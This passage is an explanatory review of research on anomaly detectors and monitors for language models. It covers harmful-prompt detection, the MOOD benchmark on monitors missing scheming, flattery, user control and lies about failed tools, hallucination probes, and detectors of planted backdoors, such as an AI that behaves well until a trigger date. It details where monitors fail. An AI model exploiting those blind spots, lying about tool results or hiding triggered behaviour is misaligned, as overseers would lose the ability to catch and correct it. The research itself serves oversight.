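Llorente-Saguer tested six versions of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The harmful prompts were 520 requests from the widely used AdvBench collection, and the normal ones were 520 new instructions from the same source as the reference set. The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964. When the detector flagged 90 per cent of the harmful prompts, between 87.5 and 92.8 per cent of all the prompts it flagged were harmful. Since the two groups were the same size, this implies that it also flagged about 7 to 13 per cent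 of the normal prompts.

Harmful prompts produced unusual angles in both models, but safe prompts alone would not have shown whether those angles would be larger or smaller than normal. In the chat version of the larger model, normal angles averaged 1.18 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27, and harmful ones averaged 1.80, about 2.3 standard deviations above the normal mean. In the chat version of the smaller model, normal angles averaged 1.76 and harmful ones averaged 1.32, about 2.4 standard deviations below the normal mean. A detector that flagged only large angles would have worked on the larger model and failed on the smaller one.

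Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by its AUROC on the test prompts, which inflates the figures. The effect is probably small, since every layer scored above 0.88. He did not test prompts written to evade the detector.

### Harm, topic or style?

The offensive posts in the *Trust The Typical* tests are addressed to other people, while the safe prompts are requests to an assistant. An inoffensive post would also differ from these requests, and this comparison doesn't show that the detector would let it through.

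The tests in other languages have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.98 for toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But they compared the toxic prompts in every language with the same general collection of safe prompts, so a detector that flagged all Turkish text would also have done well on Turkish. The AUROC was just as high for English, so differences in language can't fully explain the results. The detector could still raise many false alarms on harmless Turkish text that this test wouldn't reveal.

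Across all six models, the angles of AdvBench prompts varied five to nine times less than those of normal prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely reason is a shared sentence template, which would produce nearly identical activations at the last token. He considers this the main empirical limitation of his work.

His strongest result is open to the same doubt. LatentBiopsy separated AdvBench from the harmless part of XSTest with an AUROC of 1.000. Those harmless prompts use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), so the detector wasn't simply reacting to violent vocabulary. But XSTest consists of questions and AdvBench of commands, and a detector that only recognized commands could separate them just as well.

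In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on style. Probes trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones classified new prompts from the same collections with over 98 per cent accuracy. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95 per cent on the same data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79 per cent of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to 4 per cent.

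Much of the separation those probes found in the activations therefore came from phrasing. Anomaly detectors might behave differently because they aren't trained to separate the two collections, but they have even less information about which differences matter. The distance they measure grows with any difference from the reference set that the features preserve.

If style explains part of the success, detection should get worse as harmful prompts become more like ordinary ones. Results for one version of Ganguly and colleagues' detector mostly follow that pattern:

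| Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged when catching 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval: offensive posts | 0.99 | 2% |
| AdvBench: harmful commands | 0.96 | 17% |
| OR-Bench: toxic prompts | 0.93 | 25% |
| HarmBench: varied harmful requests | 0.81 | 59% |
| BeaverTails: varied harmful requests | 0.61 | 88% |
| XSTest: harmful questions in plain words | 0.58 | 88% |

Their other version did somewhat better on the last two sets, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68. DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, reached 0.85 and 0.84. So the text of these prompts contains evidence of harm that their distance from safe prompts largely doesn't reflect.

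The OR-Bench result is the best evidence that harm itself affects how far a prompt lands from normal ones. The reference set for that test was 3,500 safe prompts from the same benchmark, worded so that overcautious models tend to refuse them. The detector still separated the harmful prompts from the safe ones fairly well, even though both dealt with similarly sensitive subjects. An operator would need a reference set of equally difficult safe prompts, and would still have to accept flagging a quarter of such prompts.

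Disguising a harmful prompt doesn't always hide it either. HILL, a method for getting around a model's safety training, rewrites harmful commands as innocent-looking questions from a student. Ganguly and colleagues' detector caught 95 per cent of these while flagging 4.4 per cent of safe prompts. However, HILL follows a recipe, so its questions may share a recognisable form. Short, plain questions that ask for something harmful are closer to the XSTest case.

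Ganguly and colleagues used pairs of responses from which human raters had chosen one, treating the chosen responses as normal and the rejected ones as anomalies. No method they tried did significantly better than chance. They attribute this to the large amount of toxic language in the chosen responses and to the close similarity between the two responses in each pair. They conclude that the method needs a carefully curated reference set. That requirement is hard to meet for an overseer who has only a record of a system's past operation to use as a reference.

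### Failures missing from the training data

Overseers worry about misconduct by the assistant as well as harmful requests. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test monitors on such misconduct. Commercial monitors have already been trained on so many kinds of misconduct that researchers would struggle to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use for testing. They also had a language model check samples of the training data for these failures, and it flagged few examples, most of them wrongly.

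Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They add an anomaly detector that computes the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activation at the last token and its activations on safe training conversations. The final score is a weighted sum of the two monitors' scores. They chose the weight using known kinds of unsafe conversation and none of the seven new kinds.

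The thresholds allow alarms on 1 per cent of safe conversations of the usual kind. With a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family, the monitors flagged these percentages of each test set:

| Test conversations | Guard model alone | With distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of harm | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
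| Secret use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 98.4 |

Adding the distance raised the average for the seven new failures from 31.3 to 38.1 per cent. A third component, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text, raised it to 39.2 per cent. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both additions did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

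The bottom row matters as much as the average, because the combined monitor flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili and almost none of the insecure code. The 1 per cent false-positive rate applies only to conversations like those in the reference set, so an operator whose service attracts a new group of users could see far more false alarms. Chen and colleagues' detector had the same weakness when they added unfamiliar harmless text.

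Feng and colleagues reduced false alarms on Swahili by adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The detector then flagged 7.6 per cent of the other harmless Swahili conversations, and its average detection rate over all the harmful test sets stayed the same. However, this approach requires someone to recognise each new kind of harmless traffic and confirm that it is harmless. The added data would presumably also make the distance measure less likely to flag harmful Swahili, leaving the guard model to catch more of it.

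Their explanation for the missed failures resembles the case of the dogs and cats. In a Qwen guard model, activations for familiar conversations lay mainly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Activations for flattery and attempts at control fell along the same line, so their distances from familiar conversations were not very unusual. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training.

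Adding the distance helped much less with activations from the original Gemma model, before its training as a guard. It raised the average for the seven failures by less than a percentage point, to 32.1 per cent. So although the distance is fitted only to safe conversations, most of its benefit came from features shaped by labelled examples of harm.

Training on more varied examples of misconduct helped with some failures. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven new kinds and tested it on the seventh. The model caught 82 per cent of scheming when that was the kind left out, up from 37 per cent, but it caught 2 per cent of insecure code when that was left out.

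### An unusual request or a failing model

An alarm about a harmful request doesn't mean that the model is failing, because the model may refuse the request, as intended. A model can also fail on an ordinary request, for example by lying about the result.

Two of the six models tested in LatentBiopsy had undergone "abliteration", which removes the direction in a model's activations that is responsible for refusals. The detector's AUROC on these models was within 0.005 of its AUROC on the corresponding models that could still refuse. Llorente-Saguer sees this as an advantage, since removing a model's refusals doesn't hide harmful requests from the detector. But it also means that the score is little help in predicting what the model will do. The score describes the request, and it is about as high for a model that will refuse as for one that will comply.

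*Trust The Typical* can check an answer while the assistant is writing it, but its embeddings come from other models and depend only on the text. If an honest answer and a dishonest one use the same words, their embeddings are identical.

MOOD comes closer to testing for a failing model. Its conversations about scheming, flattery and control begin with prompts like those in the training data, so only the response is new. Adding the distance raised detection rates for these conversations by 4 to 11 percentage points, which shows that an anomaly detector can catch some misconduct that follows ordinary requests. But the activations come from a guard model reading the finished conversation, and they may not resemble those of the model that wrote the responses.

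This limits what the guard can detect when a false answer sounds normal. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist. The assistant calls the right tool, which returns an error, and then says the playlist is ready. The request and the wording of the reply are both ordinary, and only the contradiction with the error shows that the reply is false. The prediction-based score does badly on such cases because it averages over the whole conversation, in which only a few words are unexpected.

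Recording the assistant's own activations might reveal more, if the assistant represents the error differently when it is about to deny it. To test this, researchers could keep the request and the error message the same and compare the assistant's activations when it admits the error with those when it lies.

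## Do a language model's confident errors look different inside?

Researchers have run many comparisons of roughly this kind on hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. They ask a model factual questions, record its activations as it answers, and use an answer key to separate right answers from wrong ones. Hallucinations are mistakes, so the results may not carry over to deliberate deception. But hallucinations are common and easy to label, and many look normal from outside, since a model can state a wrong birthplace as fluently as the right one. The model is also highly confident in some of them, as the image classifier was when it labeled dogs as trucks, and in those cases checking its output probabilities wouldn't expose the error either.

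### Evidence that activations track truth

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, compared the activations of LLaMA models for genuine and fabricated answers, and reported that the models reacted differently to the two. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They found that much of the useful information is at the tokens of the exact answer, such as the one word naming the birthplace in a long reply about someone's life. A monitor that records only the last token of a response, like Chen and colleagues' detector, may therefore miss some of it. Orgad and colleagues also report that a model's activations can encode the correct answer while the model consistently gives a wrong one.

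However, a probe trained on one dataset often failed to detect errors in another, and when probes did transfer, they mostly did no better than the model's output probabilities. The researchers conclude that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than one. A probe trained on trivia questions may therefore not work on arithmetic. There is even less reason to expect an anomaly detector, which is trained without labelled errors, to respond to falsehood in general.

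In another experiment, they sampled many answers to each question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes on the model's activations were good at recognising questions to which it gave many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. The probes were much worse at recognising confident errors, where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67.

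### Recall with the wrong result

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject of the question. Recall often produces true answers, so a probe that detects recall can appear to detect truth.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to write that Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as true, and that he was born there, which is false (he was born in Honolulu). Obama actually taught law in Chicago and earned his degrees in New York and Massachusetts, but the example still illustrates the point because the association makes both statements sound right. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston may give her birthplace as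 Portland because Portland is a plausible city.

Cheang and colleagues build on earlier work that describes factual recall in three steps. The early layers collect the subject's attributes at the tokens of its name. In the middle layers, attention (the operation that moves information between tokens) carries these attributes to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then select the attribute that answers the question.

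To find out whether a false answer came from this process, they run the prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that information about the subject no longer reaches the last token. They then compare the model's probabilities for the next token without the block, *P*, and with it, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

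The divergence is zero if the block changes nothing. Suppose the block lowers the probability of "Chicago" for Obama from 0.8 to 0.1, and the probability of "Portland" for Johnston from 0.15 to 0.1. If all other words count as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.28 nats for Obama and 0.003 nats for Johnston.

The threshold is the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A false answer with a divergence above the threshold counts as an associated hallucination, meaning the answer results from something the model has learned about the subject. Any other false answer counts as an unassociated hallucination.

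The test used 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, made from Wikidata, a public database. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly. Of its false answers, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 (84 per cent) were unassociated, the kind that proved easy to detect.

Associated errors were more common in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least-viewed group, 5 per cent of the answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent, so unassociated errors were still more than twice as common as associated ones. If users mostly ask about popular subjects, though, associated errors could be a substantial part of the hallucinations they see.

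### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for associated and unassociated errors. Each probe learned from 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and they tested it on 200 of each. They also tried two scores that don't use activations at all. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five random splits of the data:

| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
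|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability and the subject's popularity did not help distinguish associated errors from true answers. The model gives both kinds of answer with about the same confidence, and the people they concern are about equally well known.

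The best probe for associated errors beat chance, but not by enough to be practical. At a threshold where it caught 70 per cent of these errors, it also flagged 42 per cent of correct answers. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors caught 87 per cent while flagging fewer than 8 per cent of correct answers. Asking the model five times and checking whether its answers agreed gave AUROCs of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. An operator would face both kinds of error at once, and training a probe on a mixture reduced its AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

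All these probes learned from labelled errors, so an AUROC of 0.69 is probably higher than an anomaly detector could achieve with the same activations.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 errors of one kind, replacing each false answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. When trained and tested on unassociated errors, the model refused 82 per cent of new questions, compared with 33 per cent when trained and tested on associated errors.

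The model trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors also refused 28 per cent of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of the questions it had been answering correctly. The feature it had learned to respond to was therefore no more common in associated errors than in correct answers.

### How much the sorting decides

Part of this contrast follows from the method, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by an internal measurement and then tested whether internal measurements could detect them. An error counted as unassociated if blocking the subject made little difference. Little information about the subject was reaching the last token in these cases, so a different-looking activation there is to be expected. The researchers acknowledge this circularity for attention. As independent support, they report that corrupting the activations at the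 subject's tokens or at the last token disturbed associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

The choice of threshold matters too. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers (probably many) must fall below it, and these depend on the subject no more than some unassociated errors do. Associated errors all depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, but the definition doesn't require them to resemble correct answers in every other respect. The failure to detect associated errors is therefore more informative than the success in detecting unassociated ones.

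An operator could still benefit a great deal from detecting only unassociated errors. If a monitor removed all of them from this sample and nothing else, the share of false answers would fall from 71 to 29 per cent. But every remaining error would have passed a check of the model's internal states, and Cheang and colleagues warn that a detector that accepts such errors could make people overconfident in the model's answers.

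The prompts all asked for short facts about people, so the proportions could be quite different for long answers or for models that reason step by step before answering.

### Which hallucinations leave a geometric trace?

Other detectors reduce a response's activations or attention to a single number that describes their geometry. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three such measures on Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden score is the logarithm of the volume that a response's token activations span. Matrix entropy measures how evenly those activations spread across directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

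The researchers wrote correct answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and counting words, then altered them in five ways and had the model read the results. With the three subjects mixed together, the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault were:

| Fault in the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
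| Added doubt, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated, contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Wrong numbers produced the weakest signal, even though most people use "hallucination" to mean a factual error. Contradictory answers looked more normal than correct ones on the hidden score in nearly every comparison. An overseer would therefore have to know which fault to expect before choosing a measure. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, since each comes from whichever layer worked best.

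Some measures detected wrong numbers much better within a single subject than across mixed subjects. The hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.69 for history and 0.53 for counting. When the subjects were mixed, its AUROC was 0.57 because the scores varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose anomaly scores average 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong answers in one subject, and 10 and 12 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC is 0.92 within each subject but only 0.71 when the two are pooled, because wrong answers in the low-scoring subject look more normal than right answers in the high-scoring one. A monitor for a general-purpose assistant has to cover many more than two subjects.

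Yeats and colleagues removed most of this effect by comparing each answer with six copies in which they had raised or lowered the number by 1, 2 or 5. They measured how far the original's score was from the copies' average. For slightly wrong numbers in all three subjects, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score to 0.96.

The gain is impressive, but the model was only reading wrong answers that the researchers had written. If a model has learned a wrong date, its own wrong answer may well look more normal on this test than the altered copies, even if one of the copies is right. The method also requires someone to find the answer and know how to alter it sensibly.

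Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, examined text that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had itself generated from three sets of 15 prompts. Some prompts gave almost no context ("It is"), some were ambiguous ("The bank announced record levels of"), and some combined technical terms in ways the model had almost certainly never seen. Korun expected each set to produce its own kind of hallucination with its own geometric signature.

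The unfamiliar combinations had the shortest last-layer activations of the three sets in 19 of 20 runs, with an average length of about 237 compared with 246 and 244 for the others, but the difference from the context-free prompts was statistically significant in only four runs. Korun could not reliably tell the context-free and ambiguous prompts apart. Some other differences seemed highly significant when Korun treated every generated token as a separate case, but largely disappeared when each prompt counted once, because tokens from the same prompt resemble each other. The same mistake could affect other studies of activations.

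Korun compared kinds of prompt, not true and false statements, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about errors. Still, it agrees with Cheang and colleagues' results in one respect: activations look somewhat unusual when a model has little relevant material to draw on, and much less so when it draws on familiar material and makes an error.

### Sentence embeddings have a similar blind spot

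Some detectors, like *Trust The Typical*, use sentence embeddings from separate encoders instead of the activations of the model that wrote the answer. When such a detector fails, the model's activations may still contain the information the detector lacked.

Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that these encoders learn to give similar embeddings to texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence form, whether or not the texts are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" should therefore have very similar embeddings as answers to a question about Australia's capital. Invented institutions or mechanisms should be easier to detect because they bring in vocabulary that doesn't belong with the question.

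Marín tested the prediction about similar answers on 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, each paired with a true and a false answer. A score comparing the direction from question to answer with the usual direction for true answers had an AUROC of 0.535. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged.

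Marín also found that results on HaluEval, a popular benchmark, were misleading. The test was to identify the true answer in a pair by choosing the one whose embedding was closer to the question's. Random guessing would be right half the time. Across four encoders, this method was right for 88 to 97 per cent of HaluEval pairs, where a language model had written the false answers on request, but for only 69 to 78 per cent of 212 pairs where a person without expertise had made up the false answers from memory.

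When Marín had a Claude model write false answers to the same 212 questions, the figures were similar, at 73 to 76 per cent. Machine authorship alone therefore doesn't explain why the benchmark is easy. One person wrote all the human answers, so the exact figures may not generalise.

### Sensitivity instead of position

Disturbing a language model can affect two of its answers differently even when it is similarly confident in both. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) uses this possible difference to detect "stubborn hallucinations", which are false answers that a model gives confidently and repeats when asked again.

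They suppose that a model learns a fact from many different contexts, so many of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) support the answer and small changes to them do little harm. They think a stubborn error comes from memorising a few noisy examples, so fewer weights support it. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. Suppose that changing one weight by *w* raises the loss by ½λ*w*², where the curvature λ is 1 for a fact and 2.5 for a stubborn error. At *w* = 0, the model is equally confident in both answers, and the slope of the loss is zero for both. At *w* = 0.1, the slopes are 0.1 for the fact and 0.25 for the error, so changing the weight distinguishes them.

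Measuring the full curvature of a large model would take far too much computation, so Liew and colleagues use a substitute. The model answers the question, and a separate tool finds the key name in the answer. The method then computes the gradient *g* of the loss for that name, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight in the model's last layer. Next, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again, giving *g′*. The score is

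$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way. A gradient of length 2 whose direction hardly changes, with a cosine of 0.9, scores 0.2. One of length 5 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 3. The method requires neither labelled errors nor a reference set, although setting a threshold for alarms would require some data.

To test the score on stubborn errors, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers agreed. Across two Llama models and three sets of questions, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78. It was the highest of the seven methods each time, by 0.005 to 0.12 over the runner-up. The researchers also computed the largest curvature directly for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors in Llama-3-8B. The curvature was 2.5 times as large for the errors on average, and it correlated closely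 with the score (0.86).

Curvature may not explain all of this. A method that only measures disagreement among sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.76 on one of the same sets, so the filtering can't have removed all differences in confidence. The score may also partly measure confidence, because the gradient tends to be smaller when the model gives its answer a higher probability.

Another problem is that the theory concerns small disturbances, but the noise in Llama-3-8B was about 14 times as large as the representation of the question. The method may therefore work for a different reason than the one Liew and colleagues propose.

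The method's advantage also depends on how correctness is judged. On a broader test that included all errors, the method had the highest AUROC in all 12 comparisons when answers were judged by similarity in meaning to a reference answer, but in only 6 of 12 when they were judged by overlap in wording.

An overseer can use this method only with access to the model's weights, and it is slower than ordinary generation because it requires two gradient computations per answer. It works best when the answer contains a name, and less well for code or long arguments. It may also flag rare facts that the model has memorised correctly. Liew and colleagues consider this caution desirable where errors have serious consequences, but an operator whose users mostly ask about obscure subjects might disagree.

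The method might not catch the Chicago error. Liew and colleagues select errors by how consistently a model repeats them, and Cheang and colleagues by how much they depend on the subject. Many errors probably meet both conditions, but a strong association learned from thousands of documents doesn't seem like the narrow memorisation that the method is supposed to detect.

### Do the states overlap, or only the scores?

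Probe scores for errors and correct answers overlap, but the evidence doesn't establish how far the internal states themselves overlap. For associated errors in LLaMA-3-8B, the best probe's detection rate exceeded its false-positive rate by about 0.28. The total variation distance between the activations for associated errors and correct answers must therefore be at least about 0.28, so the states do not overlap completely. For unassociated errors, the same reasoning gives a distance of at least 0.8.

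The distance could be larger than the probe's poor performance suggests. The probe was trained on 2,000 examples, and each activation had 4,096 entries. It read a single layer at the end of the prompt, before the answer tokens where Orgad and colleagues found the most information. Training it on more examples or reading activations from a better place might improve its performance.

Cheang and colleagues also report a silhouette coefficient, which measures how cleanly two groups form separate clusters. It was 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers but only 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. In so many dimensions, a value near zero is weak evidence that the states overlap. The three-standard-deviation fault in the Gaussian example would have a coefficient of only about 0.0005, although a probe detects that fault easily.

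Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, provide more direct evidence that activations contain information which the final answer doesn't reflect. They gave eight models 500 factual questions each and studied the failures, where the model didn't rank the first token of the right answer highest. In 23 to 42 per cent of these failures, they could still decode that token from the middle layers, meaning that it scored higher there than up to eight wrong answers of the same type. A control probe trained on random labels did this in 10 to 15 per cent of failures. Three decoding methods all succeeded on the same failure in only 10 to 16 per cent of cases, so the result depends considerably on the method.

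An overseer can't apply this test directly because it requires knowing the right answer. A monitor could instead look for a strong rival to the model's answer, although rivals may also appear when the model is right.

Gradient sensitivity scores use the model's weights and a second run on a disturbed input, so they could separate errors from facts even if the recorded activations for the two overlapped completely. Their success therefore doesn't show that a monitor reading only those activations could do the same.

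State overlap is most likely where the training text is wrong. Suppose someone picked half of the people in the training text at random and swapped their birthplaces everywhere they appear. The model would learn and recall the false birthplaces in the same way as the true ones, so the two sets of activations would have the same distribution, apart from traces of other facts that conflict with the swap, such as a person's first language. There is more hope of detecting the Chicago error, because the training text also gives Obama's real birthplace, and the competition between Honolulu and Chicago may leave a trace that a better detector could find.

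## Can anomaly detectors find hidden behaviours planted in language models?

Planted behaviours are a cleaner test of anomaly detectors than natural errors, because nobody can be sure what happened inside a model when it made a mistake such as giving a wrong birthplace. Researchers train a model to behave one way on most inputs and another way when a trigger appears, so they know which cases a detector should flag. ARC recommends testing mechanistic anomaly detection on these backdoors because one model then contains two clearly different mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a method tells them apart.

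The task is also easier than searching a model for a backdoor that may not exist, because the detector receives the input that triggers the behaviour and only has to recognise it. ARC suggests making the task harder by requiring the defender to choose a method before an attacker decides how to plant the behaviour.

### Reasons instead of distance

ARC's method starts from a regularity in a model's predictions. In the vault example, the regularity is that the diamond appears on camera. This pattern is very specific, because millions of pixels have to form a diamond, cameras at different angles have to agree, and the diamond has to stay the same from moment to moment. The overseer looks for an explanation of how the model arrives at this pattern on a reference set of nights without tampering. The explanation might be, roughly, that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.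 On a new night, the overseer checks whether that explanation still applies.

The normal explanation for why the diamond appears on camera fails if a thief hacks the cameras or swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of video. The diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but in the swap, a very large disturbance happens to leave the scene looking the same. ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action leaves that reason intact, we might as well not call it theft.

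Let *f(x)* be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond. For a new input *x\**, we ask how much of the difference between *f(x\*)* and the reference average the normal reasons can account for. Suppose *f* is the sum of two internal quantities, *a* and *b*. On the reference set, *a* averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and *b* is always 0. Two new inputs both give *f* = 5. The first has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0, so the normal reasons account for all of the difference. The second has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4.5, so they account for a tenth of it. A distance detector would flag the first input because it is five standard deviations from the reference average, although the model has done nothing new.

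Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave a similar example in an interview with Daniel Filan. If a model has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, Xu doesn't want an alarm as long as the model adds them in the same way.

Xu does want an alarm for an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then attacks. Suppose testing ended on day 40. Any explanation of why the AI behaved well in testing has to mention that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds, and the overseer can step in without knowing what the AI was about to do.

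The same rule can cause false alarms, as Xu acknowledges. An AI tested only before 2024 would trigger one on 1 January 2024. Filan gives the example of an AI that runs the Russian military command during an attempted coup. To respond well, it has to think about a problem it has never met. An overseer could describe the AI's usual reasoning broadly enough to cover the new problem, but that description might also cover "wait until you can take over". Xu calls Filan's objection extremely valid.

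He is more hopeful when new cases come from the same source as the reference set. He argues that with a million reference examples, an overseer could flag every mechanism that hasn't appeared before and expect a false-positive rate of around one in a million. That seems optimistic if many harmless mechanisms are rare. If 1,000 of them each occur once in a million cases, about 370 will be missing from the reference set, and these will cause a false alarm about once in 2,700 cases.

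One ARC overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's research programme. While ARC worked on a definition of "explanation", Erik Jenner and his collaborators proposed running experiments without that definition.

### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI ran a series of such experiments on "quirky" language models, which answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The model learns to answer as accurately as it can when the name is Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule that sometimes gives the right answer when the name is Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes Bob's rule for addition, which is to add one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 gives 36.

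The detector's reference set contains only easy questions with Alice's name. The detector then has to flag the questions with Bob's name among hard questions that name either Alice or Bob. This setup is meant to mimic an overseer who can check a model's easy work but not its hard work.

EleutherAI's first detector used probes that predicted the model's answer from each layer's activations, and looked for unusual patterns in their predictions. It had an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

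But a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with two groups of 16 names. The reference set used four names from Alice's group, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve from Bob's group. None of the test names appeared in the reference set, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob's group. The original method did significantly worse on this version.

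EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Among those fitted only to the reference set, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest average AUROC, at 0.87. A method called quantum entropy reached 0.94, but it also used the unlabelled test cases. It gives extra weight to the direction in which those cases vary most relative to the reference set. That direction is likely to separate the characters if many of the cases are Bob's, but an overseer waiting for the first failure has no set of cases that includes many failures.

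Some of the detectors come closer to ARC's idea of reasons by looking for unusual patterns in how attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention operation, affect the model's yes-or-no answer. They use attribution patching to estimate how much the answer would change if one head's output were replaced by, for example, its average. The best version reached 0.85, and combining these effects with activations didn't help much.

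### A second model

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B in reserve to check whether the methods worked on another model. Johnston and colleagues later reported these AUROCs for both models, giving the average over detectors and the best result for each task:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
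| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Outside arithmetic, the detectors mostly performed close to chance on Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that detectors can be very good on some tasks, but none works across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging in an update on the experiments and said it was giving this work a lower priority.

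The table somewhat overstates the contrast between the models. Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so there was little for a detector to find. Sentiment was hard for the detectors on Mistral too. That leaves city populations, where the best AUROC fell from 0.99 on Mistral to 0.58 on Llama, although Llama had learned the rule.

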